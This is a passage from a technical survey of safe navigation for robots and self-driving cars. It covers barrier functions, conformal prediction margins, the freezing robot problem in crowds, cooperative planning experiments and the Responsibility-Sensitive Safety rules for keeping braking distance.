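| Filtered actions, all obstacles | 72.3% after 600 million steps | 0.4% after 1,200 million steps |

A simpler test, with a simulated car near one fixed obstacle, helps explain the difference. Park and colleagues could calculate exactly which of the car's states were unsafe. The agent trained with DODGER recognised 94.7% of the unsafe region, compared with 71.2% for the agent trained on filtered actions, and raised fewer false alarms.

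The choice of barrier mattered as much as how it was used. When DODGER's barrier was replaced with one based on the collision cone, which excludes the same relative velocities as a velocity obstacle, the robot reached its goal in only 23% of runs. It collided in 1% and ran out of time in 76%, an example of freezing, even though training never got past the second of four difficulty levels. The cone excludes any velocity that would eventually lead to a collision, even with a distant obstacle, so a crowd can leave few directions open. A barrier based only on distance let the robot learn the task, but the robot's turning commands were close to the limit 87% of the time, compared with 5% for DODGER's barrier.

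The finished robot walks without a filter, which saves computation but leaves its actions unchecked. In a trial with five pedestrians, the real robot reached its goal without a collision, although *h* briefly fell below zero three times. Twice, this happened because the detection software merged two people standing close together and then misjudged their speed. The other time, a pedestrian's estimated speed was 0.9 m/s, above the 0.8 m/s limit used in training. A filter would have received the same faulty measurements, so it might have made the robot dodge people who were standing still.

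*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) safeguards the real system without restricting what the agent learns from. The agent practises in a model learned from its own experience, where it can make any mistake. On the real system, the agent may take its next action only if a simple backup controller could very probably still return the system to a safe region afterwards. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. This requires a backup controller that reliably keeps the system in that region, which is harder to provide when people are walking through it.

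### Sizing the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set the size of a safety margin. It produces a prediction region, an area expected to contain another agent's future position with a stated probability.

For example, a designer might record 99 cases in which a program predicted where a pedestrian would be one second later, and measure how far off each prediction was. For 95% coverage, the designer takes the 95th smallest error. If that is 0.4 m, the robot stays at least 0.4 m from each new predicted position.

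Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, give a short proof of why this works. If the new case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. In general, the *k*-th smallest of *n* errors gives a coverage of

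$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

The proof holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, because a poor predictor just produces larger circles. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with a finite radius requires at least 19 past prediction errors.

Higher coverage can make the robot too cautious. To get 99% from the same data, the designer must use the largest of the 99 errors. If the program once missed by 1.2 m, every circle becomes three times as wide. The robot will then collide less often, but it may no longer go between two people it could have passed safely.

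### When the robot changes how others move

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. More precisely, the errors must be "exchangeable", meaning that their order carries no information. To meet this condition, *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) assumes that the robot does not affect how the obstacles move, a common assumption in robot planning.

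But people do react to robots. Suppose a designer collects the 99 errors while the robot drives without a margin, and people step out of its way. The designer then adds the margin, the robot keeps its distance, and people walk differently, so the old errors don't describe the new situation. If the designer measures again and changes the radius, the robot's behaviour changes again.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. In each round, they run the robot with its current margin, measure the prediction errors, and move the radius most of the way towards the newly calibrated value. They tested this on simulated vehicles crossing each other's paths, comparing four rounds of 250 runs with a single calibration of 1,000 runs. The table shows the results of 200 test runs with two vehicles, only one of which used a margin. A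 run succeeded if that vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Margin | Collisions | Successes | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 57% | 6.10 s |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 90.5% | 7.64 s |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 96.5% | 6.67 s |
| Calibrated repeatedly, with the predictor retrained each time | 1.5% | 97% | 6.83 s |

Calibrating once eliminated collisions but made successful trips take 25% longer, and almost one run in ten failed because the vehicles blocked each other. Repeated calibration recovered most of the lost time but led to one collision in 200 runs, or three with retraining. Binny and Dixit aimed for regions that missed the other vehicle's position at most 15% of the time. The regions calibrated once missed it only 0.3% of the time, so they were much larger than necessary.

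With three vehicles, all using margins, the regions calibrated once were instead too small. They missed 40% of the time, against a target of 10%. A designer therefore cannot assume that an outdated margin will be large enough. Repeated calibration with retraining raised the success rate from 88.5% to 97% and eliminated collisions, but it lengthened the average trip from 11.0 to 11.9 seconds. When Binny and Dixit repeated the calibration without retraining, the average trip took 13.3 seconds, and the radii began to change again after four rounds.

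Hundreds of runs per round would be hard to collect among real pedestrians, so Huang and colleagues have the robot simulate the runs. Before it moves, the robot simulates how the crowd would react to its current plan, calculates new radii from the simulated errors, and adjusts the plan. It repeats this until the plan and radii settle or it reaches a set number of rounds. The reliability of the radii therefore depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians behave.

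Repeated calibration also leaves the early rounds without a guarantee, since the coverage is certain only once the radius has settled. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a radius large enough to be safe and shrink it gradually. They assume a known limit κ on how strongly others respond, such that changing the radius by 1 m shifts the other agents' paths by at most κ metres. If *r* is the current radius and *q* is the radius that the latest data support, the next radius has to cover *q* plus any shift caused by the change itself:

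$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \kappa\,(r - r_{\text{new}}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa}$$

In a simulation with one drone flying among five others, the radius started at 8 m and κ was 0.6. The first round of data supported a radius of 1.31 m, but the formula allowed the radius to shrink only to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. After five rounds, the radius was about 1 m. The drone's score for progress towards its goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68, and the regions still contained the other drones' paths at least 90% of the time, as intended.

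The drones never collided under any method, including those without the extra allowance. The other five drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they reacted little to changes in the first drone's margin. A simulation of a car and a pedestrian was more demanding, because the pedestrian moved away from the car and the predictor did not account for this. A radius of 0.54 m, based on old data, gave the car an easier route, but the pedestrian almost always left the predicted region. The new method settled at 0.78 m and kept the promised coverage.

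The method requires a starting radius that is known to be safe and a reliable value for κ. If people react more strongly than κ allows, the guarantee fails. The proof that the radius will settle also requires κ to be below one third. In the drone simulation κ was 0.6, so the proof did not apply, although the radius still settled.

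## A robot in a crowded cafeteria: too much caution and the case for expecting cooperation

When people react to a robot, a margin based on old prediction errors may no longer fit. But a robot in a dense crowd may depend on those reactions, because there is often no way through unless people make room. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how a planner that ignores this cooperation judges every way forward unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. They called this the freezing robot problem.

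### Why better predictions are not enough

Many planners predict each person's path separately and then search for a route through the gaps. Small random changes in how people walk add up, so the region each person might occupy grows the further ahead the planner predicts.

Suppose two people are walking side by side, 3 m apart, and each is surrounded by a region whose radius starts at 0.3 m and grows by 0.4 m per second. The gap between the regions is 1.6 m after one second, 0.8 m after two and zero after three. A robot that needs three seconds to reach the gap will treat it as closed, although the two people will probably leave plenty of room.

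*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this growth an "uncertainty explosion". Some researchers tried to contain it with more accurate models of how people walk, or by capping the uncertainty. In a doctoral thesis, Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this helps only in sparse crowds. Suppose the planner knows everyone's future path exactly. It then looks for the robot path with the lowest cost:

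$$\min_{f_R} \; c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)$$

Here *f*R is the robot's path, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the known paths of the *n* people, and the cost *c* combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. Because the people's paths are fixed, an extra person can only block routes, so the lowest cost rises as the crowd fills the floor. Uncertainty about where people will walk makes this worse by spreading some risk of collision over more of the floor.

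Even a few people can cause the problem if they walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go around the whole row. Trautman shows a recording of a similar group meeting a single pedestrian. Before the group noticed the pedestrian, their projected paths ran straight ahead, side by side. Afterwards, they all adjusted their paths, which opened a space.

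"Perfect prediction" in this argument means knowing the paths people would take if the robot had no effect on them. Stopping would be the right decision if people held their course whatever the robot did, but they usually make way, and the planner does not account for this.

### One prediction for everyone

A planner could instead predict how people will respond to each path the robot might take. Trautman warns that if the model assumes everyone will give way, the robot will plan as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and "potentially dangerous". The thesis instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and calculates a single probability for all the paths together:

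$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n) = \frac{1}{Z} \; \psi \; p(f_R)\, p(f_1) \cdots p(f_n)$$

$$\psi = \prod_{\text{pairs}} \; \prod_{t} \left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d(t)^2 / 2h^2}\right)$$

The terms *p*(*f*R) to *p*(*f*ₙ) are the separate predictions, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term ψ makes close approaches unlikely. It contains a factor for every pair at every moment *t*, which depends on the distance *d*(*t*) between the two. With α = 0.99 and *h* = 0.5 m, for example, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same spot, 0.40 at half a metre apart and 0.87 at a metre apart.

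Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on in a corridor. Predicted separately, each has a 45% chance of going straight, a 35% chance of moving half a metre to their own right and a 20% chance of moving a full metre. The table covers only the moment they pass each other and leaves out three combinations that mirror those shown.

| Robot moves aside | Person moves aside | Separate predictions, multiplied | Factor for distance | Product |
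|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 0.203 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.158 | 0.40 | 0.063 |
| 1 m | 0 m | 0.090 | 0.87 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.123 | 0.87 | 0.106 |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.070 | 0.99 | 0.069 |
| 1 m | 1 m | 0.040 | 1.00 | 0.040 |

Each of them, considered separately, is most likely to go straight, but the most probable joint outcome is that both move half a metre. The robot follows its own part of that outcome for one step, takes new measurements and recalculates.

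The real calculation covers whole paths and several people at once. The program draws many sample paths for the robot and each person, then weights each combination of paths by ψ. A more advanced version also uses data on where customers tend to go, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain.

A weakness of this method is that the robot acts on the most probable outcome, however bad the less probable ones are. A 10% chance that the person will walk straight on does not affect the robot's choice as long as some other outcome is more probable. The expected-reward calculation in the first section does not have this weakness.

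### The cafeteria experiment

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m through the lunchtime crowd, between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planner received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Over about three months, the team attempted around 800 runs and completed 488.

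An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. If the robot came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, the operator stopped it, and the run counted as unsafe. Unsafe runs are therefore those in which the operator thought a collision was likely, rather than those in which one happened. The team acknowledges that the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd.

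The non-cooperative planner, which predicted each person separately, was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. The basic cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. The cooperative version that also predicted people's destinations was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, less than a third of the non-cooperative planner's rate.

Part of that gap arose because the non-cooperative planner faced denser crowds. The team grouped the runs by density, and 46% of the non-cooperative planner's runs fell into the four densest groups, compared with 19% for the best cooperative planner. The non-cooperative planner's failure rates in each group imply that about 48% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the best cooperative planner. That is still about 2.4 times the cooperative planner's rate.

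The more cautious planner was less safe. Trautman and colleagues explain that it had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd, so it tried to creep along the walls, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. The cooperative planners more often went into the crowd, and people made room.

A third type of planner only reacted to what was directly ahead. It drove straight towards the goal at up to 0.3 m/s, predicted half a second ahead and chose the fastest speed that looked safe. It was never unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out, much as the underwater vehicle waited outside a shipping lane.

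Six people also drove the robot by remote control in 85 runs, and the operator never had to stop it. According to the 2013 abstract, the best cooperative planner performed "comparably" with these drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre. That description fits its travel times better than its safety, since all five of its runs in the two densest groups were unsafe. The paper also says that the human drivers did better at every density. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), lowers the density in the abstract's claim to 0.8 people per square metre.

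### When someone does not make way

A robot that counts on people to yield may run into someone who has not seen it or does not want to move. Trautman replies that the robot's observations eventually outweigh its expectation. As the robot gets closer and the person keeps going straight, it predicts that they will not yield and goes around them.

In the corridor example, if the person's behaviour raises the probability that they will go straight from 45% to 95%, the product for the robot moving half a metre while the person goes straight becomes 0.133. The product for the robot moving a full metre is 0.165, so the robot stops relying on the person and makes all the room itself.

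This works only if the robot gets the evidence in time to act on it. The cafeteria robot could stop from 0.3 m/s in half a second, which takes about 8 cm, so it could decide very late to stop. At 1.5 m/s with the same braking, it would need 1.9 m. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faster robots, or about robots with no operator nearby.

People also have to notice the robot. The first version was a low platform with a camera and a laptop, and customers hardly noticed it once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The team then built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

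The robot can also account for uncertainty about cooperation in its plan. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) uses the game-theory concept of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a "pure" equilibrium, the robot expects one definite action from each person, which the paper calls "too assertive". A "mixed" equilibrium assigns a probability to each action, so the robot still allows for a person who walks straight on.

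### Replaying a recorded crowd

In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) tested a faster cooperative planner on recordings of real pedestrians. They removed one person from a recording and gave the planner that person's start and destination. This guaranteed that a route existed and let them compare the planner's performance with a human's.

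They completed 242 runs. The table covers the 181 shorter ones, each about 10 m long. No recorded person came within 21 cm of another in these runs, so the first column of results shows how often a planner passed closer than people do. The second column shows how often its path was more than 25% longer than the person's.

| Planner | Passed within 21 cm | Path over 25% longer |
|---|---|---|
| New cooperative planner | 5% | 1% |
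| Same cooperative model, searched by random sampling | 17% | 62% |
| Reactive planner | 24% | 48% |
| Learned policy | 17% | 1% |

The second row shows that a cooperative model is not enough. Even with 100,000 random samples, the planner rarely found the outcomes in which everyone made a little room, and it took long detours. The new planner instead started from likely paths and improved them step by step.

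The learned policy in the table was the best of five that Trautman and Patel trained in different simulated crowds. A policy trained in a corridor with 15 people froze or wandered, and 71% of its paths were over 25% longer than the person's. The longest was almost 24 times as long. A policy trained in the same corridor with 5 people took more direct paths but passed within 21 cm of someone in 21% of runs.

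These tests cannot settle the dispute over cooperation, because recorded people do not react to a robot. The recorded people still make room for the person removed from the recording, which helps a planner that happens to move as that person did. Trautman and Patel suggest using the tests to rule planners out, because a planner that fails on a recording will probably fail in a real crowd.

Trautman and Patel also had a reason to distrust simulators. The random-sampling planner had no collisions in a popular crowd simulator, but it passed too close to someone in 17% of the recorded runs. They attribute the difference to simulated people who give way too readily.

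### Training with people who never yield

A robot that learns among such people may learn to push through them. In *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) made their robot invisible to the simulated people so that it would not learn an "extremely aggressive policy" that forces everyone to yield. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) still uses this set-up for the same reason.

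If people never respond to the robot, it has to do all the avoiding. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a test with 30 simulated people who behaved this way. The robot reached its goal in 88% of runs and collided in the other 12%, the best result among the methods compared. Training under these conditions keeps the robot from relying on people who will not yield, but it also keeps the robot from learning about the cooperation that makes dense crowds passable.

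In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to classify each person as cooperative or not from how they have been moving, much as Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's robot estimated whether a person was "concerned". The robot keeps a smaller distance from cooperative people, and a learned policy sets how far ahead it plans.

They tested this in a simulated crowd of 20 people, where either none or half of them made way for the robot. They compared it with Liu and colleagues' method and with ORCA, a standard planner that assumes everyone will do half of the avoiding. Each result comes from 250 runs.

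| Method | People who make way | Collisions | Timeouts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 10 of 20 | 7.2% | 8.0% | 12.2 s |
| ORCA | none | 24.4% | 9.2% | 12.2 s |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 of 20 | 5.6% | 4.8% | 12.4 s |
| Liu and colleagues | none | 10.0% | 7.2% | 13.8 s |
| Shi and colleagues | 10 of 20 | 2.8% | 0.8% | 9.9 s |
| Shi and colleagues | none | 11.6% | 0.8% | 11.0 s |

ORCA's collision rate more than tripled when nobody made way, which supports the objection to relying on cooperation. The new method was much faster than Liu and colleagues' and almost never timed out. But when nobody made way, it had slightly more collisions (29 compared with 25) and spent about twice as much of its time closer to people than the safety distance. Some of its speed therefore came from passing closer to people. Shi and colleagues have not yet published tests of the separate components,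 so it is unclear how much the classification contributed.

### When stopping makes things worse

A robot can also avoid freezing because its designers penalised delay heavily in training. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a simulated service robot with the same penalty for running out of time as for a collision. In 30,000 test runs in a 10 m by 10 m room, it timed out less than 0.5% of the time at every crowd size. But it collided with people in 4.5% of runs with five people and 17.4% of runs with ten. Ten people in that room is only 0.1 per square metre, far less crowded than the cafeteria at lunchtime.

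Stopping whenever a collision could be near did not fix this. Malmir and colleagues tried several versions of that rule with ten people in the room. Stopping when a collision was less than half a second away reduced collisions only to 16.4%. Stopping when one was less than two seconds away raised collisions to 30.9% and timeouts to 14%, because people walked into the stopped robot.

The simulated people steered around the robot but never slowed down for it. With ten people in the room, the person was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions. Real people would presumably stop more often, and Malmir and colleagues consider it a safer failure for the robot to stop temporarily around them. They recommend simulating people who yield more realistically and putting an explicit limit on collisions, for example with a barrier function.

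Total collision counts don't distinguish a robot that hits someone from one that someone walks into. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) counts these "active" and "passive" collisions separately, alongside timeouts. Counting timeouts misses some freezing, since a robot may stop repeatedly and still arrive in time. *HiCrowd* (2026) therefore also measures the share of time steps in which the robot's speed falls to zero.

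### How much real people cooperate

*CoopUQ* (2026) reports trials with real robots among people who had not been told to avoid them. The robots succeeded in every run with one pedestrian, 94% of runs with two and 88% with three. When people surrounded a robot, it sometimes hit a wall, as the non-cooperative planner had in the cafeteria. Most timeouts happened when a robot slowed down or went back and forth among furniture while people kept walking nearby.

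Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, measured cooperation directly. In Michigan and Toulouse, 80 people built block towers in pairs in a space 3.5 m square while a robot drove between the same tables. The researchers scored how much each party's movements helped to avoid a coming collision, with negative scores for movements that made the collision more direct.

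The robot scored 0.03 in Michigan and 0.18 in Toulouse, while the people scored −0.04 and 0.02. The robot therefore did more of the avoiding than the people at both sites, and in Michigan the people did none on average. The Michigan robot weighed about 25 kg and the Toulouse robot 227 kg. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, but they cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the sites.

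Each pair worked with five versions of the robot. Two used predictors that allow for cooperation, but neither gave a clear overall advantage over simpler predictions. People and robot together got the most done when the robot did not perceive people. That version moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, so people could get out of its way, but it was close to the obnoxious robot that Trautman warned about. People felt more discomfort around it than around one of the cooperative versions.

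The robot also gained some of its efficiency by inconveniencing people. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, they reported more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly.

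## Cars keeping a safe distance: rules based on what other drivers may reasonably do

The cafeteria robot had to judge from people's movements whether they would make way. Drivers follow traffic rules and shared habits, so a designer can write down in advance what a car may expect of them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets out these expectations as rules and formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

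A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded by other cars, may have nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. A car that had to rule out every such crash could never drive on the road. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is instead based on the "duty of care" from tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. The car prepares only for the worst that other drivers may reasonably do, within stated limits on how hard they brake, accelerate or swerve.

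RSS also lets a car make others slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a stricter rule, which would have let a car change lanes only if it disturbed no one else, because the car would block traffic. RSS therefore relies on cooperation, as Trautman's robot did, but it specifies how much cooperation to assume.

It has five basic rules:

1. Stay far enough back to stop if the car ahead brakes.
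2. Leave other drivers enough room when changing lanes.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Be careful where the view is blocked.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### How much room to leave

For the first rule, suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might. In the worst case, the car behind is accelerating at that moment and continues to do so until it reacts. It then brakes until it stops. The safe distance has three parts:

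- Before it reacts, the rear car travels *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² and speeds up to *v*ᵣ + *a*ρ.
- Braking from that speed takes a further (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b*min.
- The front car travels *v*f²/2*b*max before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room.

The minimum gap is therefore

$$d = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

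Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at *b*min or harder, and the front car at *b*max or less.

Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s and *a* = 3 m/s². If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap *d*, the number of cars that can pass in an hour is 3,600 × 20/(*d* + 5).

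| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m | about 3,700 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | about 1,500 |
| 8 m/s² | no limit | 39 m | about 1,600 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 68 m | about 1,000 |

Assuming that the rear car has weaker brakes cuts the lane's capacity by more than half, even though the cars drive just as fast. Doubling the response time to one second increases the gap in the first row from 14 m to 30 m.

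Without a limit on how hard the front car might brake, the rear car has to treat it as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to choose the limits. Weast (2020), of Intel, makes the same point in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, using the example of a race car. If a car had to be ready for the car ahead to have the best brakes on any road in the world, it would always have to keep the following distance those brakes require.

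### Responding to danger

Once the gap is too short, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time, but must then brake at *b*min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *b*max.

Under RSS, a car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to speed up for that car while braking for one ahead.

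A similar formula gives the safe gap between cars side by side. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then stop moving sideways. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last.

Suppose a car changes lanes 10 m in front of another that needs a gap of 43 m. The lengthwise gap is already too short, so the danger begins when the sideways gap also becomes too short, and the car changing lanes has to stop moving sideways. If it changes lanes 50 m ahead instead, the lane change is safe. If the lengthwise gap later falls below 43 m, the car behind has to brake.

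At a junction, one route usually has priority. A car on the other route may approach as long as it can still stop before entering. The car with priority can drive normally, but a green light does not entitle it to hit someone who is already in the way. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, gives the example of a driver who has run a red light and is blocking the junction. If a self-driving car has room to stop and hits that driver anyway, it is at fault under RSS.

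A car must also try to avoid a crash by swerving or braking when another driver fails to respond properly, as long as it still responds properly to everyone else. According to Shashua, it may cross a solid line to do so. But it may not choose a minor crash to avoid a serious one, because it can't reliably tell which crash would do less harm. For example, the car that seems less harmful to hit might have a baby in the back seat.

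### What the car cannot see

Any building could hide a car approaching at enormous speed, and a driver who allowed for this could never pull out onto a main road. RSS therefore limits how fast a car must assume hidden road users are moving. The limit depends on the place and on who has priority. For example, a car passing a parked bus must allow for someone coming out from behind the bus at a moderate speed, but not at a high speed.

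The problem is harder when the car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. At 30 m/s, braking at 10 m/s², the following car needs 45 m to stop even if it reacts instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers often keep much less distance than that. Their rules let the following car assume that the car ahead is itself keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it.

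If that assumption is wrong, the following car may hit the stationary one even though neither broke a rule. The driver who swerved did break one, but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it may be unclear who is responsible in such a case.

### Not causing a crash and not being in one

The basic proof covers two cars in a single lane that start a safe distance apart. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car starts its proper response, and the formula ensures that it has enough room to stop. It never hits the front car as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*max, and the rear car's brakes and measurements are as good as assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

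Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the constraints have to hold for all the traffic participants in the scenario, so one car following them is not enough.

A manufacturer can promise only that its own car will not cause a crash as long as the assumptions hold. Other drivers may still crash into it. If a driver hits the car from behind while it waits at a red light, the car is not at fault, but its passengers may still be injured. Like the harm constraint used to train the rover, RSS does not count a crash against a car that could not have prevented it, but RSS uses fixed rules to decide this instead of a comparison with a default policy.

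This led some critics to suspect that RSS mainly protects manufacturers from liability. Shashua calls that a misunderstanding, because the rules require a car to avoid crashes that would be someone else's fault. He also reports that his team checked RSS against 37 types of crash, which cover 99.4% of some 6 million crashes in a US government study, and found that it never assigned blame against common sense. The check tested how RSS assigns blame, so it doesn't show how many of those crashes a car following RSS would have avoided.

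### Ice, good brakes and missed cars

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a paper from an Intel-funded project. They found that it compares only where the cars stop, so when the rear car has the better brakes, it can miss a collision that happens while both are still braking.

If the two cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, but the rear one brakes at 8 m/s² and the front one at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But the rear car reacts late, so it is briefly faster than the front car and gains about 2.4 m on it. If the gap were smaller than that, the cars would collide. The collision would not contradict the 2017 proof, which assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation to cover this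 case.

They are also concerned that nobody knows the true braking figures. The table shows some of the gaps they calculated for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. Braking is in *g* (1 *g* is 9.8 m/s²), and each gap assumes the worst combination of braking values within the ranges.

| Front car's braking | Rear car at 0.6–1.0 *g* | Rear car at 0.1–0.3 *g* | Rear car at 0.05–0.1 *g* |
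|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 *g* | 2 m | 264 m | 621 m |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 41 m | 338 m | 695 m |
| over 1 *g*, no limit | 72 m | 370 m | 727 m |

The last column represents ice. A car that kept 700 m back on a dry summer road would be useless, but one that kept 41 m back on ice could not stop in time. Koopman and colleagues therefore divide driving conditions into small sets, such as a flat dry highway or a hill with patches of ice, and prove a safe distance for each. The car still has to recognise which set it is in, so the uncertainty is now in that choice rather than in the proof. The designer can use forecasts and maps to help the car choose. For example, the car could switch to icy-road distances before a bridge on a freezing day.

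*VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to make this kind of judgement. It bases the rear car's assumed braking on the road surface the model reports, and when visibility is poor it adds a margin that grows with speed. In the 20 m/s example, a friction coefficient of 0.3 would limit the rear car's braking to about 2.9 m/s². The gap then has to be 64 m if the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², but only 21 m if the front car is on the same slippery surface. Two cars on the same road can differ in grip, however. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on cleared tyre tracks while the car behind slides on ice just beside them.

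*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that RSS cannot guarantee its first rule, on keeping a safe distance, if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead. Weast's answer is to build two separate sensing systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar (laser scanning). If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours. Mud on a camera lens would not affect the radar, but heavy snow might affect both systems at once, making joint failures more frequent.

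A car that responds more slowly also needs a longer gap. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving software on remote computers. If the connection added a tenth of a second to the response time, the 14 m gap would have to grow by 3 m.

Weast also partly addresses the case where the front car brakes harder than *b*max, perhaps because it has hit a fallen boulder. The fifth rule then requires the car behind to swerve if it safely can. This may prevent the crash, though the proof no longer applies.

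### A standard for assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the industry and regulators to agree on what drivers may assume. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published a standard on this subject, IEEE 2846. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that the designers of a safety model have to consider, whether or not they use RSS. A 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user, and a separate guide explains how to choose values for the assumptions.

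According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the working group that wrote the standard, it does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that the standard covers only assumptions about motion and leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. One way to find values for these assumptions is to measure what people do. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does this for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicles in four common situations.

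Two manufacturers could still choose incompatible values. Suppose one assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 6 m/s², while the other builds a car that brakes at 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the first company's car brakes at 4 m/s², it keeps a gap of 35 m when it needs 43 m. If the car in front brakes as hard as it can, the one behind hits it at about 8 m/s, although both companies have followed their own assumptions.

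*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that IEEE 2846 contains no procedure for testing whether a vehicle conforms, and no guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another. The paper presents a theory of which vehicles a test should accept, when each is tested separately, so that all the accepted vehicles are safe together.

### Effects on safety and traffic

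In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues compared the original RSS with a less cautious version by adding each to two standard driving controllers. With the less cautious version, cars drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and left smaller gaps.

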